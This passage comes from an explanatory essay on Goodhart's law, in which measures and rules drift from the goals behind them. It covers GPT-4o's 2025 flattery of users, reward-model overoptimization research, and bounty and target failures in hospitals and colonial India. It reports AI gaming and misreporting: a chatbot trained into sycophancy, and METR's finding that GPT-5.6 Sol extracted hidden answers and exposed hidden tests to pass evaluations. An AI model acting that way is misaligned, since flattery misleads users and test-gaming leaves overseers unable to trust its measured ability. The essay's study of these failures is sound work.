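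That Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early.

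OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, had reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where agreeing with someone can do a lot of harm.

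### What a thumbs-up records

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether to send her sister a furious message. It tells her she has every right to, and she clicks the thumbs-up. A month later the sisters are not speaking, and she wishes ChatGPT had told her to wait until morning. Her click recorded how she felt about the answer when she read it, not what she would think of it on reflection.

OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if the woman later complained, but she might stay satisfied for years without learning that her sister had been about to apologise. Reflection may not settle what people want either, since they can stand by a choice without having a strong view, as some of the Philadelphia patients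 with pre-ticked forms may have done.

OpenAI itself had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. So even if a user decided, after careful thought, that she wanted a chatbot to cheer her on, OpenAI might not approve of that chatbot. But OpenAI also wanted people to like its product, and when the two aims conflicted in April, it released the version people liked.

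OpenAI had stated the relevant goal in writing but had not built a test for whether the model met it. Premise 2 of the argument, that people state their goals imperfectly, therefore explains less here than it does for a botched cake order.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. Across the 11 models tested, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The study tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the April 2025 update did not introduce the problem.

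In their most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers assigned them at random to a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. Here is how people's answers differed after talking to the flattering one:

| | Flattering chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| **Belief that they had been in the right** | 25% higher |
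| **Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things** | 10% lower |
| **Rating of the chatbot's answers** | 9% higher |
| **Likelihood of using it for similar questions** | 13% higher |

In two experiments, another 1,605 people imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a single reply. Flattery had larger effects in these experiments, raising participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% in one and 43% in the other. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly than those who thought an AI system had written it, but flattery swayed both groups about equally.

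In the live chat, though, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title). Some of the difference may therefore come from being scolded. Someone who prefers a chatbot that takes her side to one that condemns her may still like a balanced answer best. The researchers did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

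It is also hard to tell how much the flattery harmed people in the live chat, because nobody knew who had been at fault in their real conflicts, and a person who was in the right has less to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because other people had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

The experiments still give good evidence that people rate agreement higher than criticism, including when most people would think the criticism deserved. They do not show what participants would endorse on reflection. After the live chat, the researchers told all the participants that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. A second round of ratings would then have been informative, but the researchers did not collect one.

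### A score that rises while the answers get worse

A reward model adds another source of error, because it only estimates which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too strongly for such an estimate. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model label pairs of answers in place of people, and trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then chose answers that scored well on a small model, the proxy, or trained a language model to produce such answers. They used the large model to check whether these answers were actually better.

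One of their methods was to have a language model write *n* answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grows, the chosen answers differ more and more from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues expressed this difference as a distance, *d*, which is the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They found that the reference score followed the formula

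*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel the improvement. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The proxy scores in this table are also invented, but they rise in roughly a straight line, as the real ones did.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Proxy score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
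| **About 6** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| **About 150** | 2 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| **About 22,000** | 3 | 2.7 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers here gives no better an answer than choosing from six, although the proxy score is three times as high. Anyone who watched only the proxy score would think the answers were still improving.

Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape, but the reference score again rose and then fell. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons did better.

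If the proxy's mistakes were only ordinary random noise, the reference score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The reference was a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The curve therefore shows how far a proxy can depart from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. This limitation matters for GPT-4o because even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would have favoured flattery whenever users did.

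In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results well, though they used another model, GPT-4, to judge the quality of responses.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much additional comparisons help. They used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement they could get grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They also cite methods that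 reduce the damage, such as combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously. They left testing with human preferences to future work, so they also leave open how far labels depart from what people want.

### Cheating on a test of ability

Developers also train models on checks that a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests. Flattery doesn't help a model pass such a check, but the model can find other ways to pass without doing the work. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made its ability hard to measure.

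METR finds out how long various tasks take a skilled person, then estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this differs from how long a model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

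On one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Elsewhere it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
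|---|---|---|
| **As failure, its usual rule** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

All three choices have drawbacks. Counting every attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which are especially informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

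The result also depends on what counts as cheating. METR's definition includes strategies the task does not allow, so whoever writes the instructions has to think of those strategies or describe them in general terms. METR believes the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

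### Writing the principles down

Developers also write long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. A reward model can learn which of two answers people preferred, but in a written document developers can also explain why they would want that answer.

OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Model Spec. Some are rules that nobody can override, and others are defaults that a user or a business can change. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but mostly explains its reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. Anthropic argues that rules are predictable and hard to talk one's way around but cannot cover every situation, which is similar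 to the case for legal standards over exact rules.

Anthropic also worries that training on a narrow rule may affect behaviour well beyond it. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that would not help them. A model trained this way might also put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs in other situations. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid flattery, and to encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This states the goal better than a thumbs-up does, but it is much harder to observe.

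Developers still have to turn such a document into training. OpenAI says agreement with the Model Spec is one of the things it considers when choosing reward signals. Some person or model therefore has to judge whether an answer complies, and that judgement is another measure. OpenAI also said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec, so it was relying partly on users' approval to teach principles that discouraged seeking that approval.

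Some evidence suggests that written principles help. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained a model using feedback from another model that applied a short list of principles. People who compared answers judged the first model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. In 2024 OpenAI reported that training models to reason about written safety rules made them better at refusing dangerous requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

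The developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on requests that a model should refuse, where a breach is fairly easy to recognise. Flattery is harder to identify, because people sometimes deserve praise. OpenAI's principle against sycophancy did not prevent the flattering update in April 2025, and the company concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. Once a test for sycophancy can block a release, developers will optimise for passing it too, so OpenAI will still need hands-on testers like those whose doubts it overruled.

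## What the cases share: how measures and rules come apart from goals

In all seven cases, what people wanted differed from what they said, ruled or measured, though not in the same way. OpenAI and the English hospitals both had trouble with numbers that stood for something else, while Elmer Palmer's claim to his grandfather's farm involved no number.

| Case | What people wanted | Statement, rule or measure | Who responded to it | What went wrong | Had anyone foreseen it? |
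|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice experiments** | The real reasons for a choice | People's own explanations | Nobody acted on them | People missed some influences and defended faces they had not chosen | Decision scientists expected people to do worse than they did |
| **Living wills** | The treatment a patient would choose | A signed form | Doctors and relatives | Wishes changed or depended on the form, and forms went missing | Supporters of the 1990 Act hoped for better |
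| **Riggs v. Palmer** | Property going to the people its owner chose | A statute on making and revoking wills | The heir | A murderer stood to inherit | Possibly, since legislators knew of a French rule against it |
| **Money supply** | Low inflation | Growth of broad money | Banks, companies and savers | Money growth stopped tracking spending | In part, by Goodhart and others at the Bank |
| **Hospital waits** | Prompt and good care | Time limits | Managers and staff | Some altered records or delayed care that no target covered | Yes, by many people |
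| **Ban the box** | Jobs for people with records, and a narrower racial gap | A ban on asking about records early | Employers | The racial gap in callbacks widened at the chains studied | Yes, by Michael Stoll |
| **GPT-4o** | Honest and useful answers | Users' ratings, among other signals | A training program | The chatbot flattered people | In part, by staff who had no test for it |

Someone objects to almost every new policy, so anyone who looks for a warning after a failure will usually find one. The warnings in the last column therefore don't show that these failures were easy to predict. To judge how much foresight they showed, we would also have to count the mistaken warnings, such as the fear that rushed doctors would make worse decisions under the four-hour limit. But the warnings in the column are evidence against premise 3 if it means that nobody could have known. Stoll had published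 his warning, and Goodhart's was in the Bank's own files.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several processes, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who cannot act on her goal directly, so she uses a measure instead.

They call the most basic variant *regressional*. If a measure contains random error, whoever picks the highest scores is picking lucky errors as well as good candidates. Suppose a firm tests job applicants, and each score is the sum of the applicant's ability and an error. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they are independent of each other. The firm's best estimate of an applicant's ability is then

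expected ability = score × (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of error),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If both standard deviations are 1, someone who scores 3 has an expected ability of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the answer is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6. Nobody has cheated, and the test favours nobody, but a firm that takes the 3 at face value will be disappointed.

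Every inexact measure has this problem. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), though, it seems the easiest of the four variants to beat, because a formula like this one corrects for it. The correction can change who gets the job. An applicant who scores 3 on the noisier test has an expected ability of 0.6, while one who scores 2 on the more accurate test has an expected ability of 1, so the firm should prefer the applicant with the lower score.

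In the *extremal* variant, a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Suppose *x* bags of fertiliser add *x* − *x*²/100 sacks to a harvest. A farmer who has never used more than five bags has gained almost a sack per bag, and may conclude that he should use as many as he can. Fifty bags would add 25 sacks, but a hundred would add none. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a different process takes over beyond some point, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. This variant is harder to anticipate, because the curve barely bends over the range the farmer has recorded.

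In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Someone might use records of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind. Gao and colleagues note that a reward model that favours long answers could fail in the same way, because padding an answer does not make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator can cause this kind of failure even if she understands the original link perfectly.

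The *adversarial* variant requires a second person whose goals differ from the regulator's. That person may already want something that the measure lets them get, or the regulator may have attached a reward to the measure, giving them a reason to raise it.

The hospitals fit the adversarial variant best. Ministers gave managers a strong reason to care about recorded waits, and some managers changed the records instead of shortening the waits. The failure of the M3 equation in 1973 mainly fits the causal variant, because the authorities' own reform ended the cartel that the equation depended on. It may also partly fit the regressional variant, if central banks chose the measure with the best record and that record was partly luck.

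Other examples fit the four-part list less well. The company treasurer on the merry-go-round helped to break the M3 equation, and his goals differed from the Bank's, so he counts as an adversary even though he may never have heard of M3. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use, and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional error. Both objections seem fair. Goodhart described a relation that collapsed, whereas in the firm's test the relation between scores and ability does not change, and the firm reads too much into a high score.

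The GPT-4o case of April 2025 involved no adversary, since users presumably rated its responses sincerely and the training program had no aims of its own. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is a measure with an additional cause that the regulator ignores. Ratings depended on whether the model agreed with users as well as on quality, so training for higher ratings also made it agree more. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a measure actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden answers in 2026 looks much more adversarial.

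The other four cases involve no measure in the relevant sense. Ban the box still resembles the causal variant, since legislators changed how employers chose by changing what employers could see. Living wills are harder to fit in, because Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the regulator's goal assigns a value to every possible state of the world, and many of the Philadelphia patients seem to have had no settled view about the states that mattered. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) counts an unknown, incoherent or conflicting goal as a separate cause of failure. He gives the example of a committee whose members want such different things that no single measure could track them all. Margo's earlier and later wishes raise the same difficulty within one person.

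### When pressing harder stops helping

Even a flawed measure can be worth using, up to a point. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study where that point lies. They treat the measure as the goal plus an error, mostly assume the two are independent, and ask what happens as someone selects a smaller and smaller share of the top scorers. The answer depends on how common very large errors are.

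Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and their ability is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The firm's test is perfectly accurate, except that a clerk accidentally gives 50 extra points to each of ten random applicants.

| Applicants the firm keeps | Their average ability |
|---|---|
| **All 10,000** | 5.0 |
| **Top 1,000** | 9.5 |
| **Top 100** | 9.5 |
| **Top 20** | 7.5 |
| **Top 10** | 5.0 |

The clerk's mistakes hardly matter to a firm that wants a thousand people. But no one's ability exceeds 10, so the wrong scores rank above all the correct ones. A firm that wants only ten people will therefore hire exactly the ten whose scores are wrong, and would do as well by choosing at random.

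El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived results for several smoother patterns. In a power law, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

| Goal | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| **Bell curve** | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving, though its correlation with the measure among top scorers very slowly fades |
| **Has a ceiling** | Exponential (large errors soon become very rare) | The goal improves, then levels off |
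| **Has a ceiling** | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its original average |
| **Power law** | Power law with fewer extreme values than the goal | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide |
| **Power law** | Power law with more extreme values than the goal | Among the top scorers, a higher score eventually goes with a lower goal |

A higher score can be a bad sign when errors follow a power law, because large errors are then often enormous. Suppose errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size, and applicants need a score of at least 10 to pass. Applicants with no ability need an error of at least 10, and such errors average 15, so those who pass score 15 on average. Applicants with an ability of 1 need an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so those who pass score 14.5 on average. Among those who pass, the less able applicants therefore have higher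 scores on average.

Even then, if errors are independent of ability, a firm that hires from everyone above a pass mark cannot expect to do worse than by picking at random, because more ability never makes the pass mark harder to reach. Stricter selection can do harm here only by losing what milder selection had gained. Strict selection is worse than none only if large errors occur mainly among the bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case of this kind, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit.

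They also offer a rough rule for power-law errors, by which selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. The rule fits goals that have a ceiling. If it applied to all goals, it would rule out most selection in real life, since few measures are that good. In one of their own examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the rule would have put the danger at about the top one in 256, but the danger appeared only at about the top one in four million.

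In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined two cases where the error depends on the goal. In the first, both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. They call the outcome "benign" because optimizing the measure keeps improving the goal without limit, even though the correlation between goal and measure approaches zero among the top scorers. In the second, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimizing the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. This happens faster when very large errors are rarer, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low value of the goal. The outcome therefore depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on how common very large errors are.

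The two papers define "strong" and "weak" versions of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law "strong" when a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the goal falls to its minimum, so they would call the firm's return to average ability "weak".

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue that the harmful outcome "plausibly represents the default" for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation. The results do not establish this, because they show what follows from various patterns of error but not which patterns are common. Majka and El-Mhamdi list that as a question for future research. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. If they are right, that is a good reason for caution when a mistake would be irreversible,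 but it does not show that the turning point is close.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a measure can correlate well with a goal overall and still lead to a poor choice. They compared 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what he has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The version with the highest measured score achieved less than 2% of the best result available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this simple example as compelling evidence about real systems.

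The formulas apply even less directly to the hospitals. They describe someone choosing among options that already exist, but a manager under pressure can create new ones, such as counting a trolley as a bed.

### How much a stated goal must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent about what she wants to keep its results acceptable. They consider goals that score only outcomes, such as curing cancer, and not how the agent achieves them. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

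They compare the agent with two others. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. To stay above it, the stated goal must contain at least

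*D*/*p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome (for whichever outcome has the best chance), and *D* is larger when good outcomes are rarer.

Dividing by *p* makes sense if we imagine a woman sending a friend to buy dinner in an unfamiliar town. She can describe one dish she likes in a few words. But if each dish has only a 1% chance of being on sale, he will have to ask for about a hundred before he finds one, so she needs to give him a long list.

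Marklund and colleagues suggest that a program that maintains a company's software might need terabytes to describe one outcome, and a list of millions or billions of outcomes. Milder assumptions give a much smaller minimum. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the figure they use for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. The true requirement could be far higher, but the formula alone does not show that meeting it is impractical. That depends on how rare good outcomes are and how often each is attainable, and nobody knows either number.

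The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. But people generalise from what they are told. A friend who hears that she hates prawn curry will be wary of the prawn salad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to allow perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. They argue that this might not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be unattainable together. If the town has run out of prawns, for example, none of the prawn dishes are available.

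They also assume that the designer fixes the goal in advance, that what she values is unrelated to what turns out to be attainable, and that the agent understands its surroundings well enough to find the best plan. Rules for people seldom meet these conditions. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, the judges in *Riggs* supplied a missing exception after the murder, and no hospital manager can consider every possible way of meeting a target. Many rules also govern actions, such as ban the box, which forbids a question. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the seven cases. Marklund and colleagues note that even current AI systems are often trained and then used without further training, so they are not explicitly pursuing such a goal while in use.

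Their other main result, a more hopeful one, is that however little information the designer can provide, some stated goal will improve on harmless inaction if the agent pursues it only moderately. In their model, "moderately" means that the agent incurs a penalty for straying from the harmless behaviour it started with. The result requires only that some ways of behaving harmlessly turn out better than others. It matches the firm's applicants and the scores of Gao's reward models, which improved before they got worse. But the theorem establishes only that such a goal and degree of effort exist, without providing a way to find them. Limiting how hard the agent tries also limits how much good it can do.

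### One measured task among several

An accurate measure can also do damage if it covers only part of a job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks more strongly draws effort away from the others.

Suppose an eye doctor has ten hours to divide between new patients and follow-up appointments, and her hospital counts only the new patients. The value of her work is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each.

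| Hours on new patients (measured) | Hours on follow-ups (unmeasured) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | √25 = 5 |
| **8** | 2 | √16 = 4 |
| **10** | 0 | √0 = 0 |

Her measured work doubles while its value falls to nothing, even though the hospital counts it correctly. It would be odd to call her an adversary, since she does exactly what the hospital rewards.

The collapse depends on the formula, which makes each task worthless without the other. If value were the average of the two numbers, it would be 5 however she divided her time. She might also work longer because of the reward. If she worked 14 hours and spent ten of them on new patients, the value would be √40, about 6.3, and the hospital would be better off than before. So the model explains how the hospital with the delayed eye appointments could go wrong, but not whether waiting-time targets did more harm than good overall.

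Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. A fixed salary can even be best if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems true of most doctors, but it will not be true everywhere. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The hospital could give follow-ups to a doctor with no targets, though patients would then have to see someone new.

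### Different failures need different remedies

It helps to ask how the person who made a rule would have reacted if someone had described the result to her beforehand. If she would have hesitated, she had not settled what she wanted. If she would have objected at once, her goal was clear, and the fault lay in her wording, her measure or her forecast. If she would have accepted the result and gone ahead, she was making a trade-off.

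A more detailed form will not help a patient with no settled wish, because it will only collect more answers that depend on how the questions are worded. She may do better to name someone she trusts to decide when the time comes, although relatives in the studies guessed patients' wishes incorrectly about a third of the time.

Better wording helps people who know what they want but have written something that allows a different result. One more sentence would have saved the cake, and legislators could bar murderers from inheriting with a single clause. Until a legislature or court adds an exception, people are unsure how the rule applies to them.

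Neither remedy would have helped English hospital patients much. The government already knew it wanted prompt and good care, and describing it better would not have made it easier to measure. The hospitals needed someone else to record their waiting times and someone to notice the missing follow-ups.

Ban the box went wrong even though the legislators had a clear goal and wrote a clear rule. An audit of job application forms would have shown that employers had removed the boxes, as the law required. The legislators needed a better forecast of how employers would react. But people with records continue to lose jobs while legislators wait for a trial to provide one.

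The failures also overlap. The M3 equation was both a poor measure and a failure of foresight, and Hart's councillors left part of their goal undecided because they had not foreseen toy cars.

### What the remedies for measures cost

The usual advice is to use more than one measure. Manheim points out that if a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and physical education do not count. Even a crude measure of those subjects reduces the pressure to drop them.

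Extra measures also reduce random error. On the noisier test described earlier, a score of 3 implied an ability of 0.6. If the firm averages each applicant's scores on four such tests with independent errors, the error's standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, and an average of 3 implies an ability of 1.5. The errors must be independent, and those of OpenAI's A/B test and thumbs-up signal were not. Manheim similarly warns that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they can cheat on all the tests, and may take up more class time. The designer also has to protect each new measure, and adding measures can leave people unsure what to concentrate on.

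Secrecy works well in exams, where pupils know the subject but not the questions. It works only if people understand the goal, since otherwise they have nothing to aim at. Secrecy also wears off, because people work out what earns a reward, and managers whose own results depend on the measure have a reason to leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best when the measure changes after each use, as exam questions do. A designer can also choose the measure after people have done the work, but then she can reward her favourites. To prevent this, Manheim suggests announcing a list of possible measures beforehand and letting a third party decide afterwards how much each one counts.

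Random audits make it risky to falsify records even when everyone knows what is being measured. If a hospital saves £300 each time it alters a record, and auditors check one record in 20, a penalty of more than £6,000 for each false record they find would make cheating unprofitable on average. Auditors who check fewer records need a larger penalty, which is hard to justify if some errors come from junior staff following a mistaken procedure. Audits also cannot detect gaming that leaves the records accurate, so the hospital that delayed eye patients' follow-ups would have passed.

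A designer can also make the measure partly random, for example by drawing lots to decide how much each part of someone's work will count. This makes gaming the measure less worthwhile, but random weights will fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may resent being judged by a lottery.

Weaker incentives make people less tempted to cheat or to neglect unmeasured work, but they also reduce the effort that the target was meant to produce. Patients waited longer in Scotland, which did not use England's sanctions. Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching an adequate standard instead of for doing as much as possible. A salesman with a fixed bonus for reaching his quota has less reason to steal a colleague's customers or harass his own, but he may also stop trying once he reaches it.

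Even when a standard is adequate, if breaching it carries heavy penalties, as with the four-hour limit, people cluster just within it. A limit may even encourage what it was meant to restrain. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes airlines that schedule crews as close as possible to the legal maximum of duty hours. Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours, though he gives no figures.

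People can notice things that numbers don't measure, such as a colleague's sloppy work, but rating other people takes time. Employees can also get good ratings by flattering their colleagues, much as GPT-4o got them by flattering its users.

The seven cases support independent record-keeping more strongly than most of these remedies, with the evidence coming from Britain's inflation index and the surveys of A&E patients. But an independent office costs money, and a government can interfere with it, as Argentina's government did. Independent records also don't help with goals that the measure leaves out.

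If a target does more harm than good, officials can drop it and keep the measure for information only, but it is difficult to keep it that way. Manheim cites the phonics check for Year 1 children in English schools. It was supposed to identify children at risk of struggling with reading, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

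## How often rules backfire and how well their effects can be foreseen

People seldom study a rule closely unless they suspect it has gone wrong, so the seven cases can show how rules fail but not how often. Also, nobody has found good evidence that one of the most repeated stories of failure happened.

### Cobras and rats

In the story behind the term "cobra effect", British officials in Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. When the officials found out, they stopped paying, and the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) reports little evidence for the story and credits the German economist Horst Siebert with coining the term in a 2001 book. A finance professor retold the story on Stephen Dubner's programme *Freakonomics Radio* without giving a source.

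British officials in India certainly did pay for dead snakes. The fullest account is the Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by an Indian conservation group that wants people to stop using the term. In the Madras Presidency, officials paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873. That May the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. Such a steep rise looks suspicious, but people may simply have heard about the money. Suspicions of breeding lasted for decades:

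| Year | Who | What they thought about breeding |
|---|---|---|
| **1873** | A London newspaper, on Madras | Some people alleged it, but there were plenty of wild snakes to catch |
| **1877** | The government of Bombay | Higher rewards would encourage it |
| **1887** | Naturalists in Bombay | "Highly improbable" |
| **1891** | Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office | It would never pay, because snakes take so long to grow |
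| **1907** | A British MP | Snake charmers were doing it |

None of these people described an actual breeder. The MP stated his claim as fact in a parliamentary question (Hansard 1907), and the minister replied only that the rewards cost too little to worry about. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Someone in India may still have bred snakes for money, since a careful breeder would have left no paperwork. But the Delhi bounty backfired only if breeders also released enough cobras to leave the city worse off, and nobody has produced a document showing that they did.

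The naturalists' secretary, H. M. Phipson, explained in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* that people in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward. He thought officials should encourage this. The practice would not have added any snakes to the wild, though the government may have paid for some that would have died young anyway.

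One official, Edward Nicholson, predicted from experience that a high reward for cobras would fail. In 1873 he tried out a reward of eight annas (half a rupee) per cobra in Bangalore, and villagers brought him as many as 20 at a time. When he cut it to three annas, far fewer came in. In his report, quoted in the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), he said he thought a low reward would make no noticeable difference to the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch them from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. The government would then spend without limit, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as ever. He expected a high reward to waste money, not to increase the number of cobras as it does in the Delhi story.

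The rat bounty in Hanoi is much better documented. In the 1990s the American historian Michael Vann opened a file in the French colonial archives that listed the number of rats killed in the city each day from April to July 1902. Kills rose from a few hundred a day to a peak of 20,114 on 12 June, then fell to none. The file contained no explanation, and Vann spent years piecing together what had happened from other archives. French engineers had built sewers under the European quarter, and rats bred in them and climbed out of the toilets. Officials feared the rats would spread plague.

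The city paid for tails because officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann explained to Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. It used tails to count dead rats, and dead rats as a sign that the rat population was shrinking. After about three months, officials found that people were gaming the payments. They noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed, and discovered that people outside the city were farming rats and others were smuggling them in from the surrounding region.

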